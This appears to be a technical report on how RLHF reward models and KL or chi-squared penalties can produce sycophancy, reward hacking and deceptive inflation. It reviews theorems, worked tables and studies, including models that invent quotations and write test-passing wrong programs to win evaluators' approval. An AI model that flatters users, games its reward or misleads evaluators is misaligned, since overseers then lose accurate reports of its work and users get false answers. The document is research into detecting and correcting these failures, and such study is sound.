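*One Bias After Another* (2026) measured how often five reward models abandoned a correct choice when the user suggested a wrong one. The rate ranged from 12% to 87%, depending on the model and the question set. The 8-billion-parameter version of one model had a lower rate than the 0.6-billion-parameter version on all four question sets. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, the rate was 22% for the larger version and 35% for the smaller one. Shapira and colleagues, by contrast, had found no benefit from larger reward models.

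### From reward to behaviour

Shapira and colleagues next tested whether the measured gap predicts a change in behaviour. They divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N sampling to a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. As N increased, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others.

The same reward model measured the gap and chose the best answer, so some relationship is unsurprising. The experiment adds evidence that the gap carries over from answers written under special instructions to the ordinary answers of a different model.

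Only one comparison involved a policy trained by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. That policy, a public checkpoint trained from the same fine-tuned model, was more sycophantic than that model. This agrees with the theory, but Shapira and colleagues did not train policies at different values of β, so they did not test how much sycophancy increases as the penalty weakens, or whether the direction of the change can reverse.

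### Sycophancy without biased mixed pairs

In Theorem 4, the learned reward can take any value for each prompt and answer. But a neural network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so what it learns on one kind of prompt can affect its rewards on another. For example, if most users in the training data are right, answers that agree with the user will usually be correct.

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) tested this by training reward models on data in which the phrase "Yes, you are right" tended to accompany correct answers. When this link was weaker in the test data, a standard reward model's worst-case accuracy fell to 47%, about the same as a random model's. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) added the phrase to some of the training responses and found that the standard Bradley–Terry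 model was also vulnerable.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a clearer exception in the DPO training of OLMo 3 7B. When exactly one answer in a training pair endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was preferred only 10.6% of the time. Yet after DPO, the model abandoned correct answers under pressure 32% of the time, up from 12%.

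They traced most of the increase to pairs in which the preferred answer came from a large Qwen3 model and the rejected one from a small Qwen3 model. The large model gave in to pressure 22.5 times as often as the small one. Training on these pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, and swapping the preferred and rejected answers reduced it to 0.6%.

The Bradley–Terry formula helps explain this. Let p_L(y) and p_S(y) be the probabilities that the large and small models produce answer y. Given two answers, one from each model, the log-odds that y₁ came from the large model are

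log[p_L(y₁)/p_S(y₁)] − log[p_L(y₂)/p_S(y₂)].

Blank and colleagues point out that the best-fitting reward is therefore log[p_L(y)/p_S(y)]. The penalised optimum is then proportional to π₀(y)[p_L(y)/p_S(y)]^(1/β). The reward favours anything that the large model does more often than the small one. If the learned reward extends to conversations in which users object, it will favour giving in to them, even if no training pair shows this behaviour. When a GPT model instead chose the preferred answers from many models' outputs, the increase was less than half as large.

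### The smallest correction

Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction. They look for the policy with the smallest KL divergence from π_β among all policies that agree with a false belief no more often than the base model does. Theorem 6 shows that training produces this policy if developers subtract a certain amount λ from the reward of every agreeing answer.

Let m_A and m_C be the averages of exp(r/β) over the base model's agreeing and correcting answers. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by m_A/m_C, and subtracting λ multiplies them by exp(−λ/β). These effects cancel when λ = β log(m_A/m_C). If this value is negative, training already reduces agreement, so no correction is necessary. Hence

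λ = max{0, β log(m_A/m_C)}.

This is the closest policy for the following reason. The divergence from π_β has two parts, one for the overall rate of agreement and one for the relative frequencies of responses within the agreeing and correcting groups. The correction leaves those relative frequencies unchanged and lowers the rate of agreement only to the base rate. A policy π scores β KL(π‖π_β) below the best possible score, so the corrected policy also gives up as little of the original objective as possible.

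If agreeing answers always have the same reward advantage over correcting ones, λ equals that advantage at every β. Otherwise, λ changes with β. The table uses the earlier example, in which evaluators slightly prefer most agreeing answers and strongly dislike the rest. The last column shows what happens if developers calculate λ at β = 1 and keep that value when they change β.

| β | Agreement without correction | Smallest sufficient λ | Agreement with λ = 0.30 |
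|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10.0% | 0 | 9.8% |
| 5 | 10.1% | 0.08 | 9.6% |
| 1 | 13.1% | 0.30 | 10.0% |
| 0.5 | 18.4% | 0.35 | 11.0% |
| 0.1 | 85.2% | 0.39 | 22.2% |
| 0.05 | 99.7% | 0.40 | 44.8% |

Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take a lot of computation and might not work on new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also propose a single λ for all false-stance prompts. This prevents sycophancy from rising on average but allows it to rise on some prompts. Separate λs never lower agreement below the base model's rate unless training would have done so anyway, while a single λ can do so on some prompts, but only to balance increases on others. If the base model agrees with false beliefs 80% of the time, the corrected policy may do so too.

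### Detecting agreement

The correction requires developers to know which prompts express false beliefs. Penalising all agreement would also discourage the model from agreeing with users who are right. Developers also need a detector for agreeing answers, which could be another language model or a classifier of the model's internal activations. Agreement can be subtle, for example when an answer mentions only the facts that support the user's view. Shapira and colleagues warn that a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit its errors.

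A fairly accurate detector can fail when the KL penalty is weak. Suppose evaluators prefer every agreeing answer by 60 to 40, the base model agrees 10% of the time, and the detector misses one agreeing answer in ten. If the penalty on detected agreement is λ = 0.405, the correct value for a perfect detector, agreement rises only to 10.4% at β = 1. At β = 0.1 it rises to 43%, because undetected answers keep their full reward advantage. Increasing λ would help little, since an unlimited penalty would still leave agreement at 39%.

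Shapira and colleagues did not test their correction, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy in best-of-N sampling by subtracting an agreement signal from the reward. *From Constitutions to Control* reports that penalising sycophancy made three models less sensitive to users' stated opinions, including on types of text excluded from training. In *One Bias After Another*, removing an internal direction associated with agreement from reward models reduced the rate of giving in from 37% to 16% for one model on one question set, but raised it from 76% to 89% for another model on a different set.

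A penalty on agreeing answers may not work when sycophancy comes from pairs that look neutral, as it did in OLMo 3. Blank and colleagues removed the 60,000 training examples most closely associated with the change in behaviour, but sycophancy did not fall. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) instead penalised DPO for using an internal representation of sycophancy to separate preferred from rejected answers. This reduced sycophancy in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters without changing the preference data, whereas methods that changed only the data or the loss failed.

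## Extreme rewards and poorly covered outputs

In most of the examples so far, the learned reward matched the evaluators' judgements exactly, so any errors in it came from the evaluators. A real reward model also has errors of its own, especially on outputs unlike those in its training data.

If the reward model's mistakes can be extreme enough, some policies get arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the base model, while being no more useful than it. Even when its mistakes are moderate, a reward model can be very accurate on average and still overrate a bad output that the base model rarely produces. The policy that maximises the penalised reward may then produce that output most of the time. A penalty based on the chi-squared divergence penalises rare outputs much more heavily and can guarantee that true return does not fall, but it still allows deception to become more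 common. The derivations and worked numbers below are this report's own unless a source is cited.

### Unlimited reward for almost no divergence

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the learned reward as r = V + X, where V is an output's true value and X is the error. What the penalty can do depends on how quickly very high rewards become rare among the base model's outputs. The reward is *heavy-tailed* if

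exp(ax) P(r > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every a > 0.

A reward distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a reward above x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Normal distributions are light-tailed, while power laws such as P(r > x) = 1/x³ are heavy-tailed.

Suppose the reward is heavy-tailed with a finite mean. Theorem 1 then implies that for any target M and any ε > 0, some distribution of outputs has an average reward above M and a KL divergence from the base model below ε. Theorem 3 shows that a language model can produce this distribution one token at a time. Neither theorem assumes anything about how the error relates to the true value.

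The proof raises the total probability of all outputs with rewards above a threshold t to c/t, for some constant c. These outputs then add at least c to the average reward. The KL divergence is at most about

(c/t) log[1/P(r > t)].

With a heavy tail, for any a > 0, log[1/P(r > t)] is less than a·t once t is large enough, so the divergence is less than c·a. Since a can be arbitrarily small, the divergence goes to zero as t grows, while the gain in reward stays at about c or more.

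True value, V, does not rise with the reward. Kwa and colleagues show in their Theorem 2 that if V is light-tailed, its average can barely change when the KL divergence is close to zero. They call this outcome *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target.

For example, suppose the error is independent of the true value and exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for x above 1. Its average is then 1.5. The table shows policies that raise the share of outputs with errors above t to 1/√t.

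| Threshold t | Share above t in the base model | Share above t in the new policy | Average error | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | one in a million | 10% | 16 | 1.06 |
| 10⁴ | 10⁻¹² | 1% | 151 | 0.22 |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.1% | 1,501 | 0.034 |
| 10⁸ | 10⁻²⁴ | 0.01% | 15,001 | 0.0045 |

True value is the same in every row. If it is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, a policy with a divergence of 0.0045 nats can change the average true value by at most √(2 × 0.0045) ≈ 0.09.

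### When the optimum does not exist

With a heavy-tailed reward, π_β does not exist. The normalising constant Z is the base model's average of exp(r/β), so it is at least exp(x/β) P(r > x) for every x. With a heavy tail, this bound grows without limit as x increases, so Z is infinite at every β. The penalised objective has no maximum either, because the policies in the table keep scoring higher as t increases. Some light tails cause the same problem when the penalty is weak. If P(r > x) falls like exp(−ax), Z is finite only when β is above 1/a.

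In practice, a language model with a length limit has finitely many outputs, so its rewards are bounded and π_β exists. Kwa and colleagues treat a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range. Suppose the error in the example can't exceed 1,000. At β = 1, almost every output of the optimal policy has an error close to 1,000. β must be above about 44 for the policy to give such outputs less than half of its probability, and a penalty that strong almost stops training from responding to ordinary differences in reward.

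### When errors are independent of value

Theorem 4 gives a much better result for light tails. If V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the average true value at the penalised optimum grows without limit as β goes to zero. Because β goes to zero, the tails must also be lighter than any exponential, like those of a normal distribution.

The formula for π_β shows why independence helps. The weight exp(r/β) is the product of exp(V/β) and exp(X/β), and when V and X are independent under the base model, the factor for X cancels:

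E_β[V] = E₀[V exp(V/β)] / E₀[exp(V/β)].

At any given β, true value is therefore as high as if the reward model made no errors. But the errors increase the KL divergence, which matters if developers limit the divergence instead of β. In the example with errors of up to 1,000, let V again be normal with standard deviation 1. At β = 1, average true value rises by 1, but the policy is about 26 nats from the base model. The policy with the highest average reward within 10 nats is the penalised optimum at β ≈ 44, which raises average true value by only 0.02. Kwa and colleagues also expect little gain in true value when developers cap the divergence or adjust β to reach a target divergence, as Ziegler and colleagues did.

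The same contrast appears without a KL penalty. Theorems 5 and 6 concern a policy that samples from the base model until the reward exceeds a threshold, again with independent errors. As the threshold rises, true value returns to the base model's average if the error's tail is heavy enough compared with that of V, and grows without limit if it is light enough. In a best-of-N simulation with up to 65,536 samples, true value kept rising with N when errors were normal. When errors were moderately heavy-tailed, true value usually rose at first, then began to fall between about 100 and 1,000 samples.

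### A misled evaluator's errors depend on value

When the error comes from a misled evaluator, it is unlikely to be independent of what actually happened. In the CUDA example, the evaluator overrates hidden failures and underrates the assistant that stopped.

More generally, an observed return is an average of the true returns that the evaluator considers possible, so the evaluator can't overrate the best possible outcome or underrate the worst. If the base model can produce both outcomes, the evaluator's error can have the same distribution for both only if the error is always zero.

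Even an evaluator with accurate beliefs about the base model makes errors that depend on value. Write U for the observed return, so that X = U − V. Accurate beliefs mean that the average of V among outputs with observed return U is U itself, which makes Cov(U, V) equal to Var(U). Hence

Cov(X, V) = Var(U) − Var(V).

This is never positive, and it is zero only if the evaluator makes no errors. But with this evaluator, training a model that controls its whole output never lowers true return, as shown earlier. So when error and value are dependent, the guarantee in Theorem 4 no longer holds, but the dependence does not always cause harm.

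Kwa and colleagues give an example in which dependence between the error and the true value does prevent improvement. The true value V is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model makes errors only on outputs with V between −1 and 1, and these errors are normal with mean 0 and variance 4. At β = 0.5, the average true value is 0.49, whereas it would be 2 if errors of the same size occurred at every value of V. As β goes to zero, the average approaches 1 and goes no higher. The paper gives a limit of 0 for conditioning on high reward, but that limit is also 1. As with the normally distributed rewards earlier, a weak penalty favours the outputs whose rewards vary most, which here are the mediocre ones.

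Misled evaluators are also an unlikely source of heavy-tailed errors. An observed return can't be higher than the best true return the evaluator can imagine, so if true returns are bounded, the evaluator's errors are too. Bradley–Terry rewards are log-odds, so a reward gap of 1,000 would correspond to a preference of e¹⁰⁰⁰ to 1, which no dataset could establish. Rewards that extreme would have to come from the reward model's extrapolation. The theorems about heavy tails are therefore mainly about lost value rather than deception, and a person reading the output might see at once that it was bad.

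### How heavy are the tails of real reward models?

Kwa and colleagues tested two public reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The larger model scored 16,000 texts generated by a Llama 2 chat model, and the smaller one scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens. Both sets of rewards looked approximately normally distributed. The larger model's rewards for random tokens were harder to classify, but Kwa and colleagues consider generated text the more relevant test.

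Random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched for token sequences with high rewards. The best one had a reward of only 2.2, and the chat model gave it a log-probability of about −1,340. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.4 nats from the chat model and would gain less than 0.03 in average reward. Even at β = 0.01, the penalty would be more than four times the gain.

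These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed but do not prove it, since nobody can search all possible sequences and future reward models may differ. Gao and colleagues (2023) found that optimising small reward models eventually lowered true performance. Theorem 4 implies that light-tailed errors should not cause this decline unless they depend on true value, and Kwa and colleagues think this dependence is the likely explanation.

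They did produce the failure artificially. They treated one reward model's score as the true value and added a heavy-tailed bonus based on how often the word "the" appeared. They then trained a 1-billion-parameter model, adjusting β to keep the KL divergence near a target. The model eventually filled its answers with "the", and its reward exceeded a billion. Clipping the rewards would have prevented this, but it can introduce errors when real outcomes vary enormously, as a trading agent's profits do.

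### Errors on outputs the data barely cover

A reward model can mislead training even without extreme tails. The paper that Lukas summarises studies *error-regret mismatch*, in which a reward model is accurate on average over its training data but leads to a bad policy. The error is the average absolute difference between learned and true rewards, divided by the range of the true reward. A policy's *regret* is its shortfall from the best possible return, divided by the gap between the best and worst possible returns. A data distribution counts as safe if every reward model whose error is at most ε leads to a policy with regret below a chosen limit L.

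Theorem 4.1 is the guarantee described earlier for small enough errors. The paper also shows how small the error must be to guarantee regret below L when there is no penalty. This bound is proportional to the lowest probability of any state-action pair in the data, and it is within a factor of √2 of the best possible bound. If the rarest pair makes up one in a million of the data and L is 0.1, the average error must be below about one in 14 million, and in some environments it must be even lower.

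Theorem 4.2 shows that, under penalised training with any continuous penalty and any fixed penalty strength β, a data distribution is unsafe if it covers bad behaviour too thinly. Specifically, the distribution is unsafe if some deterministic policy has the worst possible return and the situations and actions it produces have a total probability of at most ε/(1 + C) in the data. The constant C depends on the environment, that policy, L, the type of penalty and β.

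Theorem 6.1 applies this to RLHF with a KL penalty, when the comparisons used to train the reward model come from the reference policy. The distribution of this training data is unsafe if, for every prompt, some low-reward answer is sufficiently unlikely under that policy. Lukas expects this to hold for real language models, because they give most possible answers a tiny probability. He gives the example of harmful answers in which a cat emoji replaces every space. Such answers would hardly ever appear in the training data, so the reward model could overrate them with almost no increase in training error.

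A calculation for one prompt shows how β and coverage interact. Suppose good answers have a true reward of 1, bad ones have a true reward of 0, and the base model gives a bad answer with probability q. The reward model is right about good answers but gives bad ones a reward of 1 + δ. By the earlier formula for a constant gap, the penalised optimum gives a bad answer 90% of the time when

δ = β {ln 9 + ln[(1 − q)/q]}.

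The average error is q(1 + δ).

| Bad answers in the base model | Reward needed at β = 0.1 | Average error at β = 0.1 | Reward needed at β = 1 | Average error at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.7 | 0.017 | 7.8 | 0.078 |
| 0.01% | 2.1 | 0.0002 | 12.4 | 0.0012 |
| One in a million | 2.6 | 0.000003 | 17.0 | 0.00002 |

Strengthening the penalty tenfold raises the average error required for this failure by less than a factor of seven. Making the bad answer 100 times rarer lowers the required error by a factor of 60 to 80. In the last row, only about one comparison in 500,000 would include a bad answer. If the reward gap is fixed, a low base rate offers some protection, but it also leaves fewer chances to discover that the reward model is wrong about the rare answers.

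In this worst-case analysis, a distribution is unsafe if even one sufficiently accurate reward model leads to a bad policy, however unlikely training is to produce that model. Lukas notes that deep learning usually does better than its worst case, and that nobody has established how many real failures have this cause. He calls the results weak evidence that current alignment methods aren't ready for high-stakes use. The results also concern true return in general, so the overrated answer could be a lie, but could equally be harmful instructions that no evaluator would mistake for a good answer.

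One response is to make the reward model pessimistic about unfamiliar answers. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) compared policies trained with and without a KL penalty. The penalised policy performed much better when the reward model was an ordinary one, but the unpenalised policy performed better when it was pessimistic. This suggests that most of the penalty's benefit in these experiments came from avoiding answers that the reward model overrated.

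### The case for a chi-squared penalty

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) propose a different penalty in *Correlated Proxies*. They assume that people choose a reward because it tracks what they want in ordinary behaviour, so the learned reward must have a positive correlation κ with the true reward across the base model's outputs. *Reward hacking* occurs when optimising the learned reward brings the true return below the base model's.

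Their penalty uses the chi-squared divergence,

χ² = E_π[π(y)/π₀(y) − 1].

Let J_r be a policy's average learned reward, and let σ and σ_r be the standard deviations of the true and learned rewards under the base model. For any policy that produces only outputs the base model can produce, Theorem 5.1 states that

[J(π) − J(π₀)]/σ ≥ (1/κ) {[J_r(π) − J_r(π₀)]/σ_r − √(1 − κ²) √χ²}.

To prove this, we rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base model, and call them v (true) and u (learned). The part of u that v does not predict, u − κv, then has mean 0 and variance 1 − κ². The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that moving from π₀ to π changes the average of any quantity by at most √χ² times its standard deviation under π₀. The average of u − κv under π is therefore at most √(1 − κ²) √χ², and rearranging gives the theorem.

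Developers can thus maximise J_r − λ√χ² with λ = σ_r √(1 − κ²). The right side of the inequality is zero for the base model, so the policy that maximises it can't have a lower true return than the base model. However, the theorem doesn't guarantee an improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which a better policy exists but the bound is never positive.

### How each penalty prices a rare output

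Suppose a policy can choose between honest and deceptive outputs, with a constant reward gap δ in favour of deception. If it deceives with probability x and the base model does so with probability p, then

√χ² = |x − p| / √[p(1 − p)].

The chi-squared penalty therefore rises linearly as deception becomes more common than in the base model, while the expected reward rises by δ for each unit of x. The optimal policy deceives exactly as often as the base model if δ is less than λ/√[p(1 − p)], and always deceives if δ is greater. Under the KL penalty, by contrast, deception always becomes somewhat more common.

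The table compares the two penalties for δ = 1.

| Base rate of deception | KL divergence if the policy always deceives | √χ² if the policy always deceives | β at which half the outputs are deceptive | λ below which all outputs are deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.6 | 9.9 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 0.01% | 9.2 | 100 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| One in a million | 13.8 | 1,000 | 0.072 | 0.001 |

When deception is 10,000 times rarer in the base model, developers can make the KL penalty three times weaker, or the chi-squared penalty 100 times weaker, before deception takes over. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that the KL penalty on an output grows linearly with the logarithm of its probability ratio, π(y)/π₀(y), while the chi-squared penalty grows exponentially with that logarithm.

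If the reward has finite variance, the chi-squared penalty also prevents heavy tails from producing large reward gains at small divergence. For the policies in the heavy-tail table, √χ² is about t, while the reward gain is only about 1.5√t. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) studies related penalties based on Rényi divergences, of which the order-2 case is log(1 + χ²). These penalties reweight the base model by a truncated power of the reward instead of an exponential. At any fixed divergence, they prevent unlimited reward inflation for a class of distributions that includes some heavy-tailed ones.

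Theorem 4.2 still applies, because the chi-squared penalty is continuous. To dominate the policy, an output with base probability q now needs a reward advantage of about λ/√q instead of β ln(1/q). A reward error of that size adds about λ√q to the average absolute error, which still vanishes as q goes to zero, but it adds λ² to the average squared error whatever the value of q. A small enough average squared error therefore rules out such a mistake in rare outputs.

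### Protection from lost value, not from deception

The guarantee covers only true return, so it permits a policy that deceives more often but is more useful overall. In the main CUDA example, the observed and true returns of the base model's three plans have a correlation of 0.997, which gives λ ≈ 0.21. The optimal policy then never stops early, logs openly 92.7% of the time and hides errors 7.3% of the time, up from 1% in the base model. True return rises from 2.25 to 3.46. Since overestimation and observed return both rise, the policy shows deceptive inflation relative to the base model. A KL penalty with β = 0.7 gives almost the same policy.

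The guarantee also requires a positive correlation, and misled evaluators can make it negative. On the hard coding task, where 80% of passing programs are fakes, passing programs are worse on average than visible failures, but the evaluator prefers them, so the theorem does not apply. Developers can't estimate κ from the misled evaluators' judgements, because calculating it requires the true reward. They would need to inspect a sample of the base model's outputs more thoroughly.

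Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties on RLHF, three simulators (traffic, pandemic and blood glucose) and a small grid world. In the RLHF test, a small reward model supplied the learned reward and a larger one stood in for the true reward. With the best coefficient for each penalty, the median true reward over five runs was 16.94 with chi-squared and 16.81 with KL, compared with 16.37 for the base model and 9.16 without a penalty. Both penalties prevented this drop, and the difference between them was smaller than the variation between the KL runs. The larger reward model could make the same mistakes as human evaluators, so the test can't show whether either penalty reduces deception.

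The grid world comes closer to deception. A robot should water tomatoes, but it also gets learned reward by standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered. Training without a penalty reduced the true reward from the base policy's 5.86 to 2.35. The true reward was 6.33 with a KL penalty on the robot's actions, and 9.17 with a chi-squared penalty on its *occupancy measure*, which is how often it takes each action in each state.

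Much of that improvement came from penalising occupancy. A small change in an agent's actions can lead it into very different situations, and Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty based only on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in every environment. In the glucose simulator, slightly lower insulin doses led to dangerous glucose levels, and neither KL nor chi-squared penalties on actions improved on the base policy. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a language model that writes a single answer, but they can differ when the model uses tools or holds a conversation over several turns.

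## Penalty strengths in practice and the behaviour of trained models

The formula for π_β describes the policy that perfect optimisation would produce. Real training starts from the base model and stops after a limited number of steps, so the trained model's behaviour may depend more on when training stops than on the penalty coefficient.

When the penalty is weak, the exact optimum can be so far from the base model that something else must be keeping the trained policy close to it. Experiments have produced models that lie about failed bookings and models that win approval for wrong answers, although later work disputes part of this evidence. Very few experiments have both varied the penalty and measured deception. The derivations and worked numbers below are this report's own unless a source is cited.

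### How far a given penalty lets the policy move

Normally distributed rewards give a simple way to translate β into a distance from the base model. Suppose the base model's rewards for a prompt have mean μ and standard deviation σ. As shown earlier, multiplying by exp(r/β) moves the mean up by σ²/β and leaves the variance unchanged. The log-ratio of π_β to the base model is r/β − log Z, and log Z is μ/β + σ²/(2β²). Averaging the log-ratio under π_β gives

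KL(π_β‖π₀) = (μ + σ²/β)/β − μ/β − σ²/(2β²) = σ²/(2β²).

Halving β therefore doubles the gain in reward and quadruples the KL divergence. The penalty, β times the divergence, always equals half the gain in reward.

A standard deviation of 1 is a reasonable assumption for the rewards. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled theirs to have this value. It is also plausible for rewards in log-odds, because two random outputs would then typically differ by about 1.4, which corresponds to an 80–20 preference. Shapira and colleagues centred the rewards for each prompt but did not rescale them, so that the same β would mean the same thing on every prompt. They compared exponentiated rewards for β from 1 down to 0.01.

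With σ = 1, the penalised optimum is 50 nats from the base model at β = 0.1 and 5,000 nats at β = 0.01. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues described as a commonly used value, it is 500,000 nats away. No real policy could move that far. In the earlier example, a policy that always gave one particular answer diverged from the base model by one nat per token. At that rate, 5,000 nats would require an answer of 5,000 tokens, and 500,000 nats would require one of 500,000 tokens, the length of a long book.

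### Why real rewards limit the distance

The normal formula fails at small β because it assumes that the base model can produce outputs with arbitrarily high rewards. At β = 0.1, the average reward under π_β is 10 standard deviations above the base model's average. Fewer than one in 10²³ of the base model's outputs would have a reward that high, and the reward model might never give one. A sample of 16,000 rewards, the number Kwa and colleagues drew from a chat model, seldom reaches beyond four standard deviations. Such a sample could support the formula down to a β of about σ/4 at best.

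Suppose instead that rewards are normal with σ = 1 but capped at 4 above the mean. About one output in 32,000 from the base model then has the maximum reward. As β goes to zero, π_β approaches the base model conditioned on those outputs, and its KL divergence from the base model approaches ln(32,000), or about 10.4 nats.

| β | Reward gain, no maximum | KL divergence, no maximum (nats) | Reward gain, maximum of 4 | KL divergence, maximum of 4 (nats) |
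|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 50 | 3.9 | 9.2 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 5,000 | 4.0 | 10.3 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 500,000 | 4.0 | 10.4 |

If the reward has a maximum, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.001 hardly changes the optimal policy's average reward or its distance from the base model, but it can still change how often the policy deceives. If the honest outputs in the top group scored just 0.02 lower than the deceptive ones, the odds of deception within that group would rise by a factor of 1.2 at β = 0.1, 7.4 at β = 0.01 and nearly 500 million at β = 0.001. A developer who saw reward and KL divergence level off therefore could not conclude that the policy's behaviour had stopped changing.

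If the set of outputs is finite, the KL divergence of π_β from the base model is also bounded, whatever the shape of the rewards. It never exceeds ln(1/q), where q is the base model's total probability of producing a highest-reward output.

### The penalty or the end of training?

A trained policy may stay close to the base model because the penalty keeps it there, because no further reward is available, or because training ended. The size of the penalty helps to distinguish these cases. A policy 10 nats from the base model incurs a penalty of 1 unit of reward at β = 0.1, 0.1 at β = 0.01, and 0.01 at β = 0.001. If reward differences are read as log-odds of preference, a 10-nat shift at β = 0.001 would be worthwhile if evaluators preferred the new behaviour just over 50.25% of the time.

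The normal model also gives the value of β at which the penalty would stop the policy at a given distance. If D is the KL divergence, solving D = σ²/(2β²) for β gives

β = σ/√(2D).

With σ = 1, this is 0.22 at 10 nats, 0.10 at 50 nats and 0.07 at 100 nats. Suppose training with β = 0.001 ends at 10 nats. If rewards were still normally distributed that far from the base model, another nat of divergence would add about 0.22 to the reward and 0.001 to the penalty, so the penalty would have done almost nothing to stop the policy there.

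This comparison assumes that the policy gains as much reward as possible for each nat of KL divergence. Real training also changes things that do not affect the reward, such as wording, and these changes add to the KL divergence. A trained policy can therefore have a large KL divergence from the base model and still gain less reward than the formula predicts.

Training length appears to be one important limit, because the policies that Ziegler and colleagues trained were still significantly short of the exact optimum after two million samples. Stopping early protects much less than a strong penalty if developers later train for longer, since nothing in the objective would keep the policy where it was.

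### Wrong answers that win approval

Lang and Forré cited *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) as an example of misled evaluators. The study compared models before and after RLHF on two tasks where the researchers could check every answer. In one, based on the QuALITY dataset, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, based on the APPS benchmark, it wrote a program to solve an algorithmic problem.

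The researchers fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models on examples of each task and then trained them with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. For the questions, they used a general reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena and a task-specific one trained on people's judgements of answers and arguments. For the programs, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. A pilot study had found that evaluators usually wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers gave a program a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. The correlation between this reward and people's judgements was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between one person's judgements and another's and 0.49 between people's judgements and correctness.

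Real people then judged the outputs for 250 questions in each dataset. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes for each question about a passage, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes for each program. They could write and run their own tests and earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Judgements that were wrong, before and after | Wrong answers that evaluators approved, before and after |
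|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Passages, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. To make the comparison fair, Wen and colleagues calculated the last column only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Evaluators used the full three minutes on passages for both models, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model than on those from the original, so they did not simply become careless.

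Evaluators' approval rose after RLHF, and so did the rate at which they approved wrong answers. If approval stands for observed return and correctness for true return, this is deceptive inflation relative to the model before RLHF. The trained model invented statistics and quotations more convincingly and argued more consistently for wrong choices. Its wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. One of them passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests.

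As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness. These models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often, so the difference came from the reward and not from reinforcement learning in general.

### Does the exact optimum predict these programs?

The programming reward depends only on whether a program passes two tests, so all programs that pass both get the same reward. The earlier result about outputs that look alike therefore applies to the exact optimum. For each problem, the share of passing programs that are wrong would be the same as in the base model, and so would the style of passing programs.

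The wrong programs could still become less readable overall, because training would replace programs that fail the simple tests with programs that pass them, and Stroebl and colleagues found that wrong programs that pass a weak set of tests tend to be less readable. But if wrong programs that passed both tests became harder to read than the base model's passing wrong programs for the same problem, the exact optimum could not explain the change. Wen and colleagues do not make this comparison.

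Correctness barely improved, which also needs explaining. Every correct program passes the two simplest tests, so the exact optimum makes correct programs more common whenever the base model sometimes solves a problem and sometimes fails those tests. Suppose that for one problem the base model writes a correct program 30% of the time, a wrong program that passes 10% of the time, and a program that fails 60% of the time. As β goes to zero, the correct share rises to 75%. Under a weak penalty, correctness would stay flat only if, for nearly every problem, either almost all of the base model's programs already passed the two tests or almost none of its passing programs were correct. Otherwise, either the penalty was strong or the trained model had not reached the optimum.

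### A dispute about the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and argued that flaws in the setup made misleading behaviour much more likely. They accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but doubt that this experiment shows how strong the effect is in ordinary RLHF.

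Their main objection is that too much of the passages was missing during training. The code cut each passage so short that in 86–88% of cases the remaining text lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but no passage. The policy usually could not determine which answer was right and the reward model could not check, so persuasiveness was the main thing left to reward.

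The published fine-tuned model already showed one symptom before RLHF began, choosing answer B in 88.5% of cases. After PPO, models in the repeated experiment chose the same letter about 98% of the time, though the favoured letter was A in some runs and B in others.

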